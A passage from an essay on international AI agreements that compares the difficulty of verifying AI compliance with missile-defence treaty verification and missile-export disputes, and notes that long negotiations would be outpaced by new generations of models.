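Compliance is also harder to observe for AI than it was for missile defences. An ABM system needed large radars and launch sites, so each side could check compliance with the 1972 treaty by satellite, and the treaty forbade interference with those satellites. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what its chips are computing. China's exports of missile technology are a less encouraging precedent. Washington and Beijing argued for years about what had been shipped and whether it broke a promise,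 even though the goods had to physically cross a border. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can be sent abroad over the internet.

Finally, the successful arguments took years to work. The American approaches on missile defence took about two years to produce a note for the Soviet leadership, and another six to produce a treaty. The weapons changed slowly enough for the original argument to remain true throughout. An AI agreement that took eight years would have to cover systems very different from those that existed when negotiations began, and each new generation of models would give both governments a new reason to reconsider what they stood to gain by racing.
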